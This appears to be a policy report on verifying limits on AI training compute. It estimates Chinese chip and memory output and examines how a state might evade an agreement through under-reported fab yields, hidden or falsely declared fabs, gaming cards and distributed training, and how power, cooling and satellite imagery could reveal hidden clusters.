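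The formula assumes that engineers can keep adding chips to a run in progress. If they have to train on a fixed-size cluster, the fastest plan is to collect chips for 142 days and then train for another 142, for a total of 284 days.

### From wafer to finished chip

A chip factory, or fab, makes circuits by projecting patterns of light onto silicon wafers, a process called lithography. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. China has never been allowed to buy them. SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer detail, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

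Defects then ruin many of the dies. If they fall at random across the wafer, the yield Y depends on the die's area A and the density of defects D:

Y = e^(−D × A)

Large dies therefore have the lowest yields. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70 per cent for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would yield 12 per cent for an 800-square-millimetre die. At the same defect density, the formula gives 18 per cent for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, and 35 per cent for the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Each chip contains two dies, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller ones for the 950 to improve its yield.

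An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by stacking thin memory dies and connecting them vertically. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. The last step, advanced packaging, is less of an obstacle than the others because China has large, experienced packaging companies.

Memory is the current bottleneck. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but that Chinese-made memory would support only 250,000 to 300,000. They also noted that, in trade talks, China had asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but had not asked for lithography machines.

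CXMT, China's largest maker of computer memory, is trying to fill the gap. In October, Popa (2026) reported in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that the company planned to start producing HBM3E, an advanced type of memory, within two months, although only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. A month later, Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was nevertheless shipping chips with HBM from a supplier it had not named.

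### What Huawei could make in 2026

Based on the memory available for each model, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The table follows Epoch AI in counting each 950-model chip as about half an H100, and attributes the rest of the total to the 910C.

| Model | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
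| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 14 per cent of the total, use Chinese HBM. The foreign stockpile is a one-off, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it up during 2026. The estimate for Chinese HBM is fragile because it allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, and assumes that CXMT reaches its planned capacity only at the end of each year. Without those two assumptions, it would be four times as high. But Downing's report suggests that even 240,000 chips may be too many.

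Another estimate of Huawei's output is much lower. The US House Select Committee on the CCP cites an official estimate that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while Patel and colleagues put that year's shipments at 805,000. Their figure includes chips with dies made by TSMC, but they also think the official estimate is too low for SMIC alone, because a small share of SMIC's advanced capacity could produce more than a million dies.

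The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including those already in stock. At two dies per chip, that is at most 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's estimate. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that implies fewer than 500,000 Chinese chips comparable to Nvidia's H200. This is close to Epoch AI's figure if "comparable" excludes the 950PR, because the remaining models come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

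The conversion to H100-equivalents is uncertain too. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek put it at 0.6, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At 0.6, Huawei's total for 2026 falls to about 800,000. Training performance may be lower still. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. If Ascend chips reached only half of the assumed 35 per cent utilisation, all the times calculated from the growing-stock formula would be 41 per cent longer.

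Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ for similar reasons. Patel and colleagues expected it to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) put output for the whole country at fewer than 20,000 in February, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Comparing output with capacity may explain part of the gap. A second producer, Hua Hong, was expected to add several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Huawei has to share these wafers with phone makers and other AI chip companies, including Cambricon, which had a target of 500,000 AI chips for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. In a breakout, the government could give Huawei all the wafers, but this would help little without more memory.

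### Stockpiled parts

Huawei's recent output depended heavily on parts it had bought before controls took effect or obtained despite them. TSMC made about 2.9 million Ascend dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, which passed them on to Huawei. The dies were enough for up to 1.45 million 910Cs, or between 0.9 and 1.15 million H100-equivalents. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use them up by around mid-2026.

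Chinese buyers also collected about 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped seven million of these stacks, enough for more than 800,000 chips, in the month between the announcement of American controls in December 2024 and the date they took effect.

A limit that counted only finished chips would not cover stored parts, such as dies and memory stacks. These parts take up less space than servers, and a packaging plant could turn them into chips without waiting for new wafers. The opening declaration would therefore have to include parts.

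### How long new production would take

The growing-stock formula converts these output estimates into training times. The next table assumes a target of 10^26 FLOP, no reserve, constant output and a data centre that is ready for each chip as it arrives.

| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents a month | Days from first installation | Chips at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5,000 | 200 | 33,000 |
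| Huawei in 2026, Chinese HBM only | 10,000 | 142 | 47,000 |
| Huawei in 2026, Chinese HBM and slower memory | 42,000 | 69 | 96,000 |
| Huawei in 2026, all sources | 73,000 | 52 | 126,000 |
| Huawei in 2028, Chinese HBM only | 83,000 | 49 | 134,000 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 of about one million H100-equivalents a year. China's memory shortage should have eased by then, but it would still be a slightly larger handicap than Huawei's weaker chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, down from 73 times in 2026, and nine times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory, up from 2.7 times. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2030 output at 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

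These amounts are small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper arguing for tighter American export controls, cites an estimate of 2 per cent for 2027. But two months of Huawei's output would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the gap could reassure a government concerned about the balance of power but not one that wanted to prevent any run of that size.

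### Expelling the monitors

The fastest way to use a monitored fab is to expel the inspectors and keep it running. The fab would continue turning wafers already in production into chips, so the times in the table could apply almost from the first day. Other governments would know about the violation immediately and could use all of that time to respond.

Other countries could cut off the fab's supplies. The House committee notes that chipmaking machines need a constant flow of spare parts, software updates and repairs, much of it from foreign companies. Losing these would probably reduce output gradually. According to the committee, Chinese fabs have already used second-hand parts and independent engineers to upgrade older ASML machines well enough to keep making advanced chips.

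An agreement that shut down the production lines would give more warning. Restarting an empty line would mean waiting for the first wafers to pass through every step. In Epoch AI's model, this wait is five months. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate of eight months for Ascend chips, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC. With a wait of five to eight months and production of 5,000 H100-equivalents a month, the whole breakout would take 12 to 15 months.

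For China, new production would matter little in an open breakout. Its existing stock of about two million H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in under two days if it were in one cluster, so a government that had given up on secrecy would use those chips first. Open production would matter more for a state with few declared chips, or one whose chips other governments had removed or disabled.

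### Under-reporting at a monitored fab

A party that wanted to stay in the agreement could declare fewer chips than its fab made, and the undeclared chips would need few wafers. A 300-millimetre wafer fits about 140 of the Ascend 950's dies, of which about 50 would work at a yield of 35 per cent. If packaging succeeds four times in five, making 5,000 H100-equivalents a month would take about 500 wafers. That is 2.5 per cent of TrendForce's figure for China's advanced output and less than 1 per cent of the capacity that Patel and colleagues expected at SMIC.

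The party might not need to hide any wafers, because under-reporting the yield by a few percentage points would conceal enough working dies. This would be harder to detect at a fab still learning a difficult process, where yields are low and vary from month to month, than at a mature fab, which would have to explain a sudden rise in defects.

Counting memory is a better check. At 2026 rates, the chips in this example would need about half of the Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expects Huawei to receive. Inspectors who counted HBM stacks at both the memory plant and the packaging plant would be far more likely to notice that much missing memory than 500 missing wafers. The check will become less effective as Chinese memory production grows, and CXMT could also understate its yield. An unreported rise from 20 to 30 per cent would give it 50 per cent more working dies.

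Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. This would make under-reporting difficult, since the fab's test results, the packaging plant's deliveries and the memory supplier's sales would all have to agree. Scher and Thiergart add that interviews and protection for whistleblowers could help inspectors check a state's declared production. However, a state that controls every company in the chain could falsify all the records together. China does not yet have that control, because it still relies on foreign tools and, for now, foreign memory.

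### Building a secret fab

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret fab for advanced AI chips infeasible today and probably for the next few years, because it would be too large and complex. They expect this to change if the computation needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, since a smaller and simpler fab would then be enough. Even then, they argue, the fab would be larger and easier to find than the cluster it supplied, so inspectors would lose the ability to find hidden clusters before they lost the ability to find hidden fabs.

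The claim about today is plausible, although the paper doesn't estimate the smallest workable fab. Five hundred wafers a month is tiny by commercial standards, but even a line that small needs lithography, etching, deposition and inspection machines, a cleanroom, and engineers who have made the process work before. A fully independent supply would also need a memory plant and a packaging line. SMIC and CXMT have struggled with yields even though they operate openly, with large budgets and foreign equipment. A secret project would have to solve the same problems with fewer people and less help.

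The argument is weaker against a fab that is visible but falsely declared. Patel and colleagues point out that a type of ASML machine sold to China for older chips can also make chips of SMIC's advanced class, if cost doesn't matter. A state could put a secret production line inside a fab declared as making car or appliance chips. Satellites would show the building but not what it made, so inspectors would need access to ordinary fabs as well as advanced ones.

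China's recent expansion shows how hard it can be to draw the distinction from outside. Patel and colleagues describe a network of fabs that they believe Huawei owns and operates, some of them outside the export controls. The House committee says that once a chipmaking machine enters China, American officials can hardly verify where it ends up. Visits require permission from Chinese authorities, can take weeks or months to arrange and take place under escort. A treaty could give inspectors stronger rights than export controls do, but they would still start with a poor record of the machines already in the country.

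For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Foreign sales records would be a good starting point, since China spent $38 billion with the major foreign suppliers in 2024. These records will become less complete as Chinese toolmakers improve. American Affairs, a policy journal, published a forecast that by 2028 every new fab in China will be able to get half its tools from domestic companies.

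### When simpler chips are enough

Huawei has already partly worked around its memory shortage. The 950PR, half of its expected output in 2026, appears to use something close to the cheaper memory found in phones. That memory moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT's. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data fetched from memory.

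Slow memory should hurt pretraining less than it hurts generating long answers. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many such answers, and Patel and colleagues judge slower memory unsuitable for it. A violator might therefore pretrain on simple chips with ordinary memory and save its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the later stages of training. Inspectors would also lose their best check on chip production, which is tracking HBM, because ordinary memory is too common to track in the same way.

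Older manufacturing processes could also be enough. The House committee warns that a Chinese designer could have a foreign factory use processes two generations older than SMIC's best to make a chip that exceeds American performance limits, even without HBM and while staying under a limit on transistors. Such chips would need more electricity and networking for the same training run, but this would matter less to a state trying to complete one run than to a company selling computing power.

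Better algorithms would make a small output of chips more useful each year. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the required output in the worked example would fall from 5,000 H100-equivalents a month to about 830 after one year and 140 after two, with the same 200-day training time. On the earlier assumptions, that last figure would require about 14 wafers a month, and the finished cluster would contain about 900 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right that a cluster of that size would be harder to find than the fab that made its chips. A state with no hidden reserve would need both, so tracking chipmaking equipment could still expose a violation when the cluster is too small to find.

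## Consumer graphics cards and training spread over many sites

A violator could use hardware that a ceiling does not count, rather than secret fabs or unaccounted-for AI chips. Graphics cards in gaming computers perform the same arithmetic as AI chips, and nobody registers them. Most proposals also exempt small clusters of AI chips. To train a large model on either, the violator would need distributed training, in which separate sites joined by ordinary network links train one model together.

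### Hardware outside the count

MIRI says its draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents so that ordinary people would never break the agreement by accident. Looser proposals exempt far larger clusters. *A Narrow Path* would ban only clusters above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so ten sites just under that limit could hold nearly 100,000 in total.

Nvidia's specifications show how its RTX 5090, a top gaming card released in 2025, compares with the H100:

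| | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 16-bit numbers | 210 trillion operations per second | 990 trillion |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Speed of that memory | 1.8 terabytes per second | 3.35 terabytes per second |
| Fastest link to other chips | 128 GB per second | 900 GB per second |

Five of these cards have slightly more peak speed than an H100 and cost about $10,000 at the launch price, roughly a third of the price of an H100. AI companies still prefer the H100 because of its memory and its links to other chips. Links between sites are slower still. Pluralis, a company that trains models over the internet, gives speeds as low as 80 megabits per second for home connections, compared with 100 gigabits per second between servers in a data centre.

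The total computing power of the world's gaming cards is hard to estimate. Ten million cards as fast as the RTX 5090 would match the peak speed of about 2 million H100s, but most cards in use are slower, and their owners would have to make them available. The largest volunteer effort so far was Folding@home, which simulates proteins on donated computers. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), it peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second, equivalent to about 7,000 H100s at 35 per cent utilisation. Sustaining that rate for 100 days would provide 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the amount used to train GPT-4.

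The number of AI chips in small clusters is easier to bound, because manufacturers' sales figures still include them. Many of these chips are probably among the 3.36 million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten could not assign to China or to a large company.

### Training over slow connections

The usual way to divide a training run is data parallelism. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites exchange their gradients, which are lists of corrections with one number for each weight, and average them to keep the copies identical.

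Home internet would be far too slow for this. Epoch AI considers a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, trained over links of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take eight days, and the full run's 235,000 exchanges would take about 5,000 years.

Engineers reduce communication between sites in two main ways. The first is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains alone for dozens or hundreds of steps and then sends only the total change in its weights. The second is to send less each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each change took 14 bits (2 for the value and 12 for its position) instead of the usual 32, so the messages shrank by a factor of 64 × 32/14, or about 146. The sites saved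 what they had left out and added it to later messages.

The sites in that run communicated once every 30 steps, so the two savings together cut traffic by a factor of about 4,400. In theory, this would reduce the 5,000 years to a little over one. Each round of the Covenant run had 20 minutes of computation and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were working 94.5 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent for INTELLECT-1, an earlier run of the same kind with a much smaller model. Another method, which the Covenant run did not use, sends one part of the model while the chips continue training.

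Data parallelism suits gaming cards poorly because each site must hold the whole model in memory, along with the extra values that training requires. By MIRI's figures, 1,280 GB is enough to train a model with about 91 billion weights. At the same ratio, a single 32 GB card could train a model with only about 2 billion.

The alternative is to give each site a few of the model's layers and pass intermediate results between sites. The sites must then communicate much more often, but this slows larger models less. Doubling a layer's width doubles the data to send but quadruples the computation, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Pluralis has also found a way to shrink the intermediate results by up to a hundredfold. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites an experiment that trained a model with a billion weights this way on cheap, older chips, with only about a 20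 per cent loss of speed.

The later stages of training are easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, most of the work is generating answers, which separate computers can do with little communication. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 of them to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports a method for further training open models on consumer-grade cards over the internet. The method used compression, matched the quality of uncompressed training, and processed data more than 40 times as fast over slow links. A violator who started from a strong open model could therefore avoid the hardest part of distributed training.

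Even when the chips are always busy, training across many sites wastes some of their work. Copies of the model that train separately diverge, and their average is worse than one model trained on all the data. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the computation by a third. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to match its quality.

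### How large these runs have been

Scott Alexander's July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, puts the largest decentralised training run at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Figures from Covenant-72B's developers support this. The model has 72.7 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Training takes about six operations (FLOP) per weight per token, so the total was about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* implies about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model of July 2025, which is roughly 1,000 times as much.

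| Run over the internet | Weights | Training compute | Share of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.01% |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.006% |

Grok 4 was a year old when Alexander wrote, so if frontier runs had kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives, the true share by then was closer to 0.02 per cent. But the gap could close quickly. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026) described plans to use the network that had trained Covenant-72B to train a model with about fourteen times as many weights.

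The size of a training run is an imperfect guide to the quality of the model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, Covenant-72B scored 67 per cent, slightly above Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. Consilience 40B scored 24 per cent, no better than guessing. Nous Research, which trained Consilience, described the run in *The Next Phase of Psyche* as proof that the method worked and said the next runs would aim for performance. Clark (2026) judged in *ImportAI 449* that users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024.

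None of this shows that gaming computers can train a large model. Covenant-72B ran at about 20 sites at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Eight B200s are about 18 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the MIRI exemption allows. The Pluralis-8B run, which *Agora* (2026) describes, was open to anyone for most of its 40 days, but its average output matched that of only about 25 H100s in a data centre.

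The 0.1 per cent figure also leaves out the leading companies' own distributed training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Google used several data centres to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. These sites are large and have fast connections, so inspectors could find them, but the companies have good reasons to keep improving the methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's latest distributed training method, which needs less bandwidth between distant data centres and copes better with hardware failures.

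### The gap in the 16-chip rule

The MIRI draft already forbids unmonitored sites from working together on a training run above its limits, but this is harder to enforce. If inspectors found a site with 16 chips, possessing them would be legal, and the owner could deny any connection to other sites. The draft also treats machines as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, a threshold chosen because it was faster than almost any connection outside a data centre. Distributed training now works over connections less than a hundredth as fast.

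Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, measured the gap for MIRI with a simulator. It predicts what a violator could train at sites of up to 16 H100-equivalents on connections of 100 megabits per second. The calculation discounts the raw computation twice:

useful compute = raw compute × η × χ

The factor η is the share of computation that remains useful when training is split between sites. Infrequent communication wastes between 2 and 10 per cent and compression about 1 per cent, but averaging many copies of the model can waste up to 85 per cent. The factor χ is a penalty for an unsuitable model size. Any amount of computation has a best balance between model size and amount of data, but small sites cannot hold a large enough model, so they train a small one on too much data.

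The next table gives the cheapest arrangement the simulator found for each of four targets. The first column shows computation after subtracting the loss from training across separate sites, and the last column also subtracts the penalty for model size.

| Target | Sites and chips | Hardware cost | After the penalty for model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the MIRI limit) | 2 sites, 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
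| 10^25 FLOP | 34 sites, 544 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 sites, 31,250 A100s | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 sites, 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The strictest limit is by far the easiest to break. Two sites are enough, partly because the draft measures chips by their speed with 16-bit numbers, while an H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit ones. At the other end, $3.8 billion buys a model only about as good as one from a well-planned run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Rahman considers the size penalty too harsh for moderate cases, because developers often choose small models that are cheap to use. But the largest run in the table is far from moderate, since it would use 51 times the ideal amount of data for its model.

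Spreading the chips out also costs time. In one data centre at 35 per cent utilisation, 75,296 H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 44 days. The simulator allows 740 days. Rahman derives this limit from a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. When all three are high, a developer who starts later with better equipment will overtake one who started early. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict agreement would slow growth to 6, 50 and 3 per cent a year, which raises T to 740 days. A successful agreement would therefore make slow, scattered runs more worthwhile. Rahman says that limiting the runs to six months would not change the main finding.

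Capping internet speed would make training spread over many sites much more expensive. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second, compared with $31 million at 100. But the average American home already uploads at 57 megabits per second, and Rahman rejects a cap that would slow everyone's connection to a fraction of its current speed.

MIRI chose to limit memory instead. Under the original rule, a violator could put 50 older A100 chips at each site. These count as just under 16 H100-equivalents but have 4,000 GB of memory, three times as much as 16 H100s, so they can hold a much larger model. The revised rule also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB, so a violator could put only 16 A100s at each site. In its April 2026 summary, MIRI said this would nearly double a violator's costs and require five times as many sites. The full report, published in May, repeats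 the site estimate but puts the extra cost at about 50 per cent for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The extra sites matter more than the money because each one needs equipment and staff, any of whom could inform on the project.

It is unclear whether the memory limit applies to gaming cards. The revised definition refers to "accelerator memory", but Rahman recommends counting only high-bandwidth memory, so that film studios with racks of graphics cards would not have to register. On that reading, a site could hold 75 RTX 5090s, with 2,400 GB of memory in total, and stay under both limits. If all accelerator memory counted, it could hold at most 40. Rahman's simulations use only data-centre chips, so they do not show how well such a site would perform.

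All these results extrapolate far beyond the experiments behind the simulator, which used at most 16 copies of models with up to 16 billion weights. The simulator's largest cases have up to 250 times as many copies. In Covenant-72B, the best check so far, sites compressed their messages 146-fold with little loss, while Rahman had assumed only 16-fold. Other assumptions favour the violator, including that the largest runs have tens of trillions of tokens of good text without repetition and that every site finishes each round on time.

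Distributed training lets a violator use hidden AI chips without a large building and a conspicuous power supply, but it takes more chips than a single cluster would, and all of them have to be missing from the count. Gaming cards don't have to be kept out of the count, because it never included them.

### Five to ten per cent of the world's computers

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, largely by controlling AI chips. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that, by the plan's estimate, training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers. He concludes that even the Chinese government could not enlist that many in secret.

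The estimate implies a modest total for consumer hardware. If the run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 100 days, it would need about 165,000 H100s in a data centre. All the phones and computers in the world would then be equivalent to 1.7 to 3.3 million H100s, after losses. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly five to nine times as much.

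Alexander's conclusion depends on the violator using average devices, but a state could choose only the best. An RTX 5090 at 35 per cent utilisation performs about 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP a day. Even if spreading the cards over many sites wasted four-fifths of that, a loss within the simulator's range, about 1.1 million cards could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. They would cost over $2 billion and draw more than 600 megawatts. The manufacturer would probably notice an order of that size, but buying the cards would be a much smaller undertaking than taking over a tenth of the world's computers.

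The estimate also has to hold as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the share of the world's devices needed falls from 5 to 10 per cent to about 0.1 to 0.3 per cent after two years. At the slower rate that Scher and colleagues use, it falls to 0.6 to 1.1 per cent. Growth in consumer hardware matters much less. Alexander expects the total to double only by the mid-2030s unless AI sets off an economic boom. If production seemed likely to double, the plan would limit it with tradable permits, redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, or do both. Redesigning chips would not affect the cards people already own.

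*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, large training runs could cease to be physically detectable within a decade. For gaming cards to become a practical way to train frontier models, methods tested at a few dozen sites would have to work at thousands, and on cards with little memory. Better algorithms would also have to help small, scattered hardware, although some of the largest past improvements helped big clusters more. The violator would also have to keep the network running for months without anyone exposing it.

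Past growth favours the sceptics. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold a year, and that the internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubts that this will happen, because small companies and volunteers are unlikely to gather enough hardware this decade. A state would have less trouble, since it could buy the cards or pay people to lend them. Payment has already drawn about $30 billion of equipment from scattered owners into Bitcoin's network. Epoch AI estimates that the same sum would buy enough AI hardware for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

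On the 5 to 10 per cent estimate, a ceiling would be reasonably well protected against a secret run at today's frontier, at least for the next year or two, but a limit as strict as MIRI's would have almost no protection. Running at 35 per cent utilisation, 430 RTX 5090s would perform 10^24 FLOP in a year. If spreading the cards over many sites wasted four-fifths of the work, about 2,200 would be needed. Nobody has yet trained a model with that much compute on gaming cards, but a large chain of internet cafés could own 2,200 of them.

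## Power, cooling and supply traces of hidden chips

A large cluster of AI chips is easier to find than thousands of scattered gaming cards, but mainly while it is running. Running chips draw electricity and turn almost all of it into heat, and both leave traces outside the building. Stored chips draw no power and give off no heat, and the roughly 550 racks in a reserve of 100,000 H100-equivalents would fit side by side on about 400 square metres of warehouse floor. Inspectors could find them only through records of purchases and shipments, the buildings prepared for them, or people who knew about them.

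The first traces of a hidden cluster are equipment orders, sometimes placed years ahead, followed by building work and cooling units. Heat and a large electricity load appear only when the state switches the cluster on, and by then it may need only 33 to 75 days to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors who spent a month confirming what they had seen would use up 40 to 90 per cent of that time.

### Electricity use

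The table gives estimates of what H100 clusters of four sizes need. The lower power figures scale up Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, and the higher ones use Teague and colleagues' figure of 150 MW for 100,000. The other rows assume eight chips per server, one switch for every 32 chips, one optical link per chip with a transceiver at each end, and air-cooled chillers that each remove about 1 MW of heat.

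| | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 120–150 MW | 12–15 MW | 1.2–1.5 MW | 0.12–0.15 MW |
| Servers | 12,500 | 1,250 | 125 | 13 |
| Switches connected to servers | 3,100 | 310 | 31 | 3 |
| Transceivers on those links | 200,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Chillers | 120–150 | 12–15 | 1–2 | None (ordinary air conditioning) |

A hidden training cluster would stand out in an electricity company's records for both how much power it used and when. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, but a training cluster's load barely changes. The largest cluster in the table would draw as much power as about 140,000 American homes, which any electricity company would notice.

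It is harder to tell what the electricity is for. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, paper mills, chip factories, chemical plants and large hospitals among the sites with similarly steady loads. Bitcoin mines resemble AI clusters even more closely, since they are also buildings full of computers that run day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

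The suspected state may also control the electricity company, in which case inspectors would be relying on the company's records. A site with its own generators would not appear in those records. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing between tens and the low hundreds of megawatts, so a military power has sources of this size outside the public grid. Off-grid power may also stop looking suspicious, because governments have begun to encourage ordinary data centres to generate their own.

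Dividing the chips among several sites weakens the evidence further. Scher and Thiergart consider 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, linked by a network to train a model together. Each site would use about as much power as 5,500 American homes, which they judge too little to reveal the site.

### Cooling equipment in satellite images

Satellites can photograph a site without the host government's permission. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for mapping large data centres lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says that cooling is especially useful because it indicates how much power a site uses, which in turn indicates how much computing it can do.

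Analysts can estimate a data centre's power capacity from its cooling equipment. They multiply the number of cooling units by the heat each can remove, then divide by a factor that accounts for heat from sources other than the computers. At Google's data centre in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site implied almost exactly the same figure. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

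This requires images with pixels of about 30 centimetres, sharp enough to count fans, and analysts who recognise the equipment. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too high for the building. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Amazon had no reason to disguise these buildings, so a state that wanted to hide a data centre could presumably make it at least as inconspicuous. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as new chips draw more power per rack, but that would not affect a reserve of older, air-cooled chips.

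The mapping also depends on leads. Epoch AI learns of many sites from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases, then uses images to locate and measure them. It found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after a newspaper reported that they existed. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its map covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The map may be missing many sites below 100 MW, which could include a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents built with newer chips.

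Smaller sites have less distinctive equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, though its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

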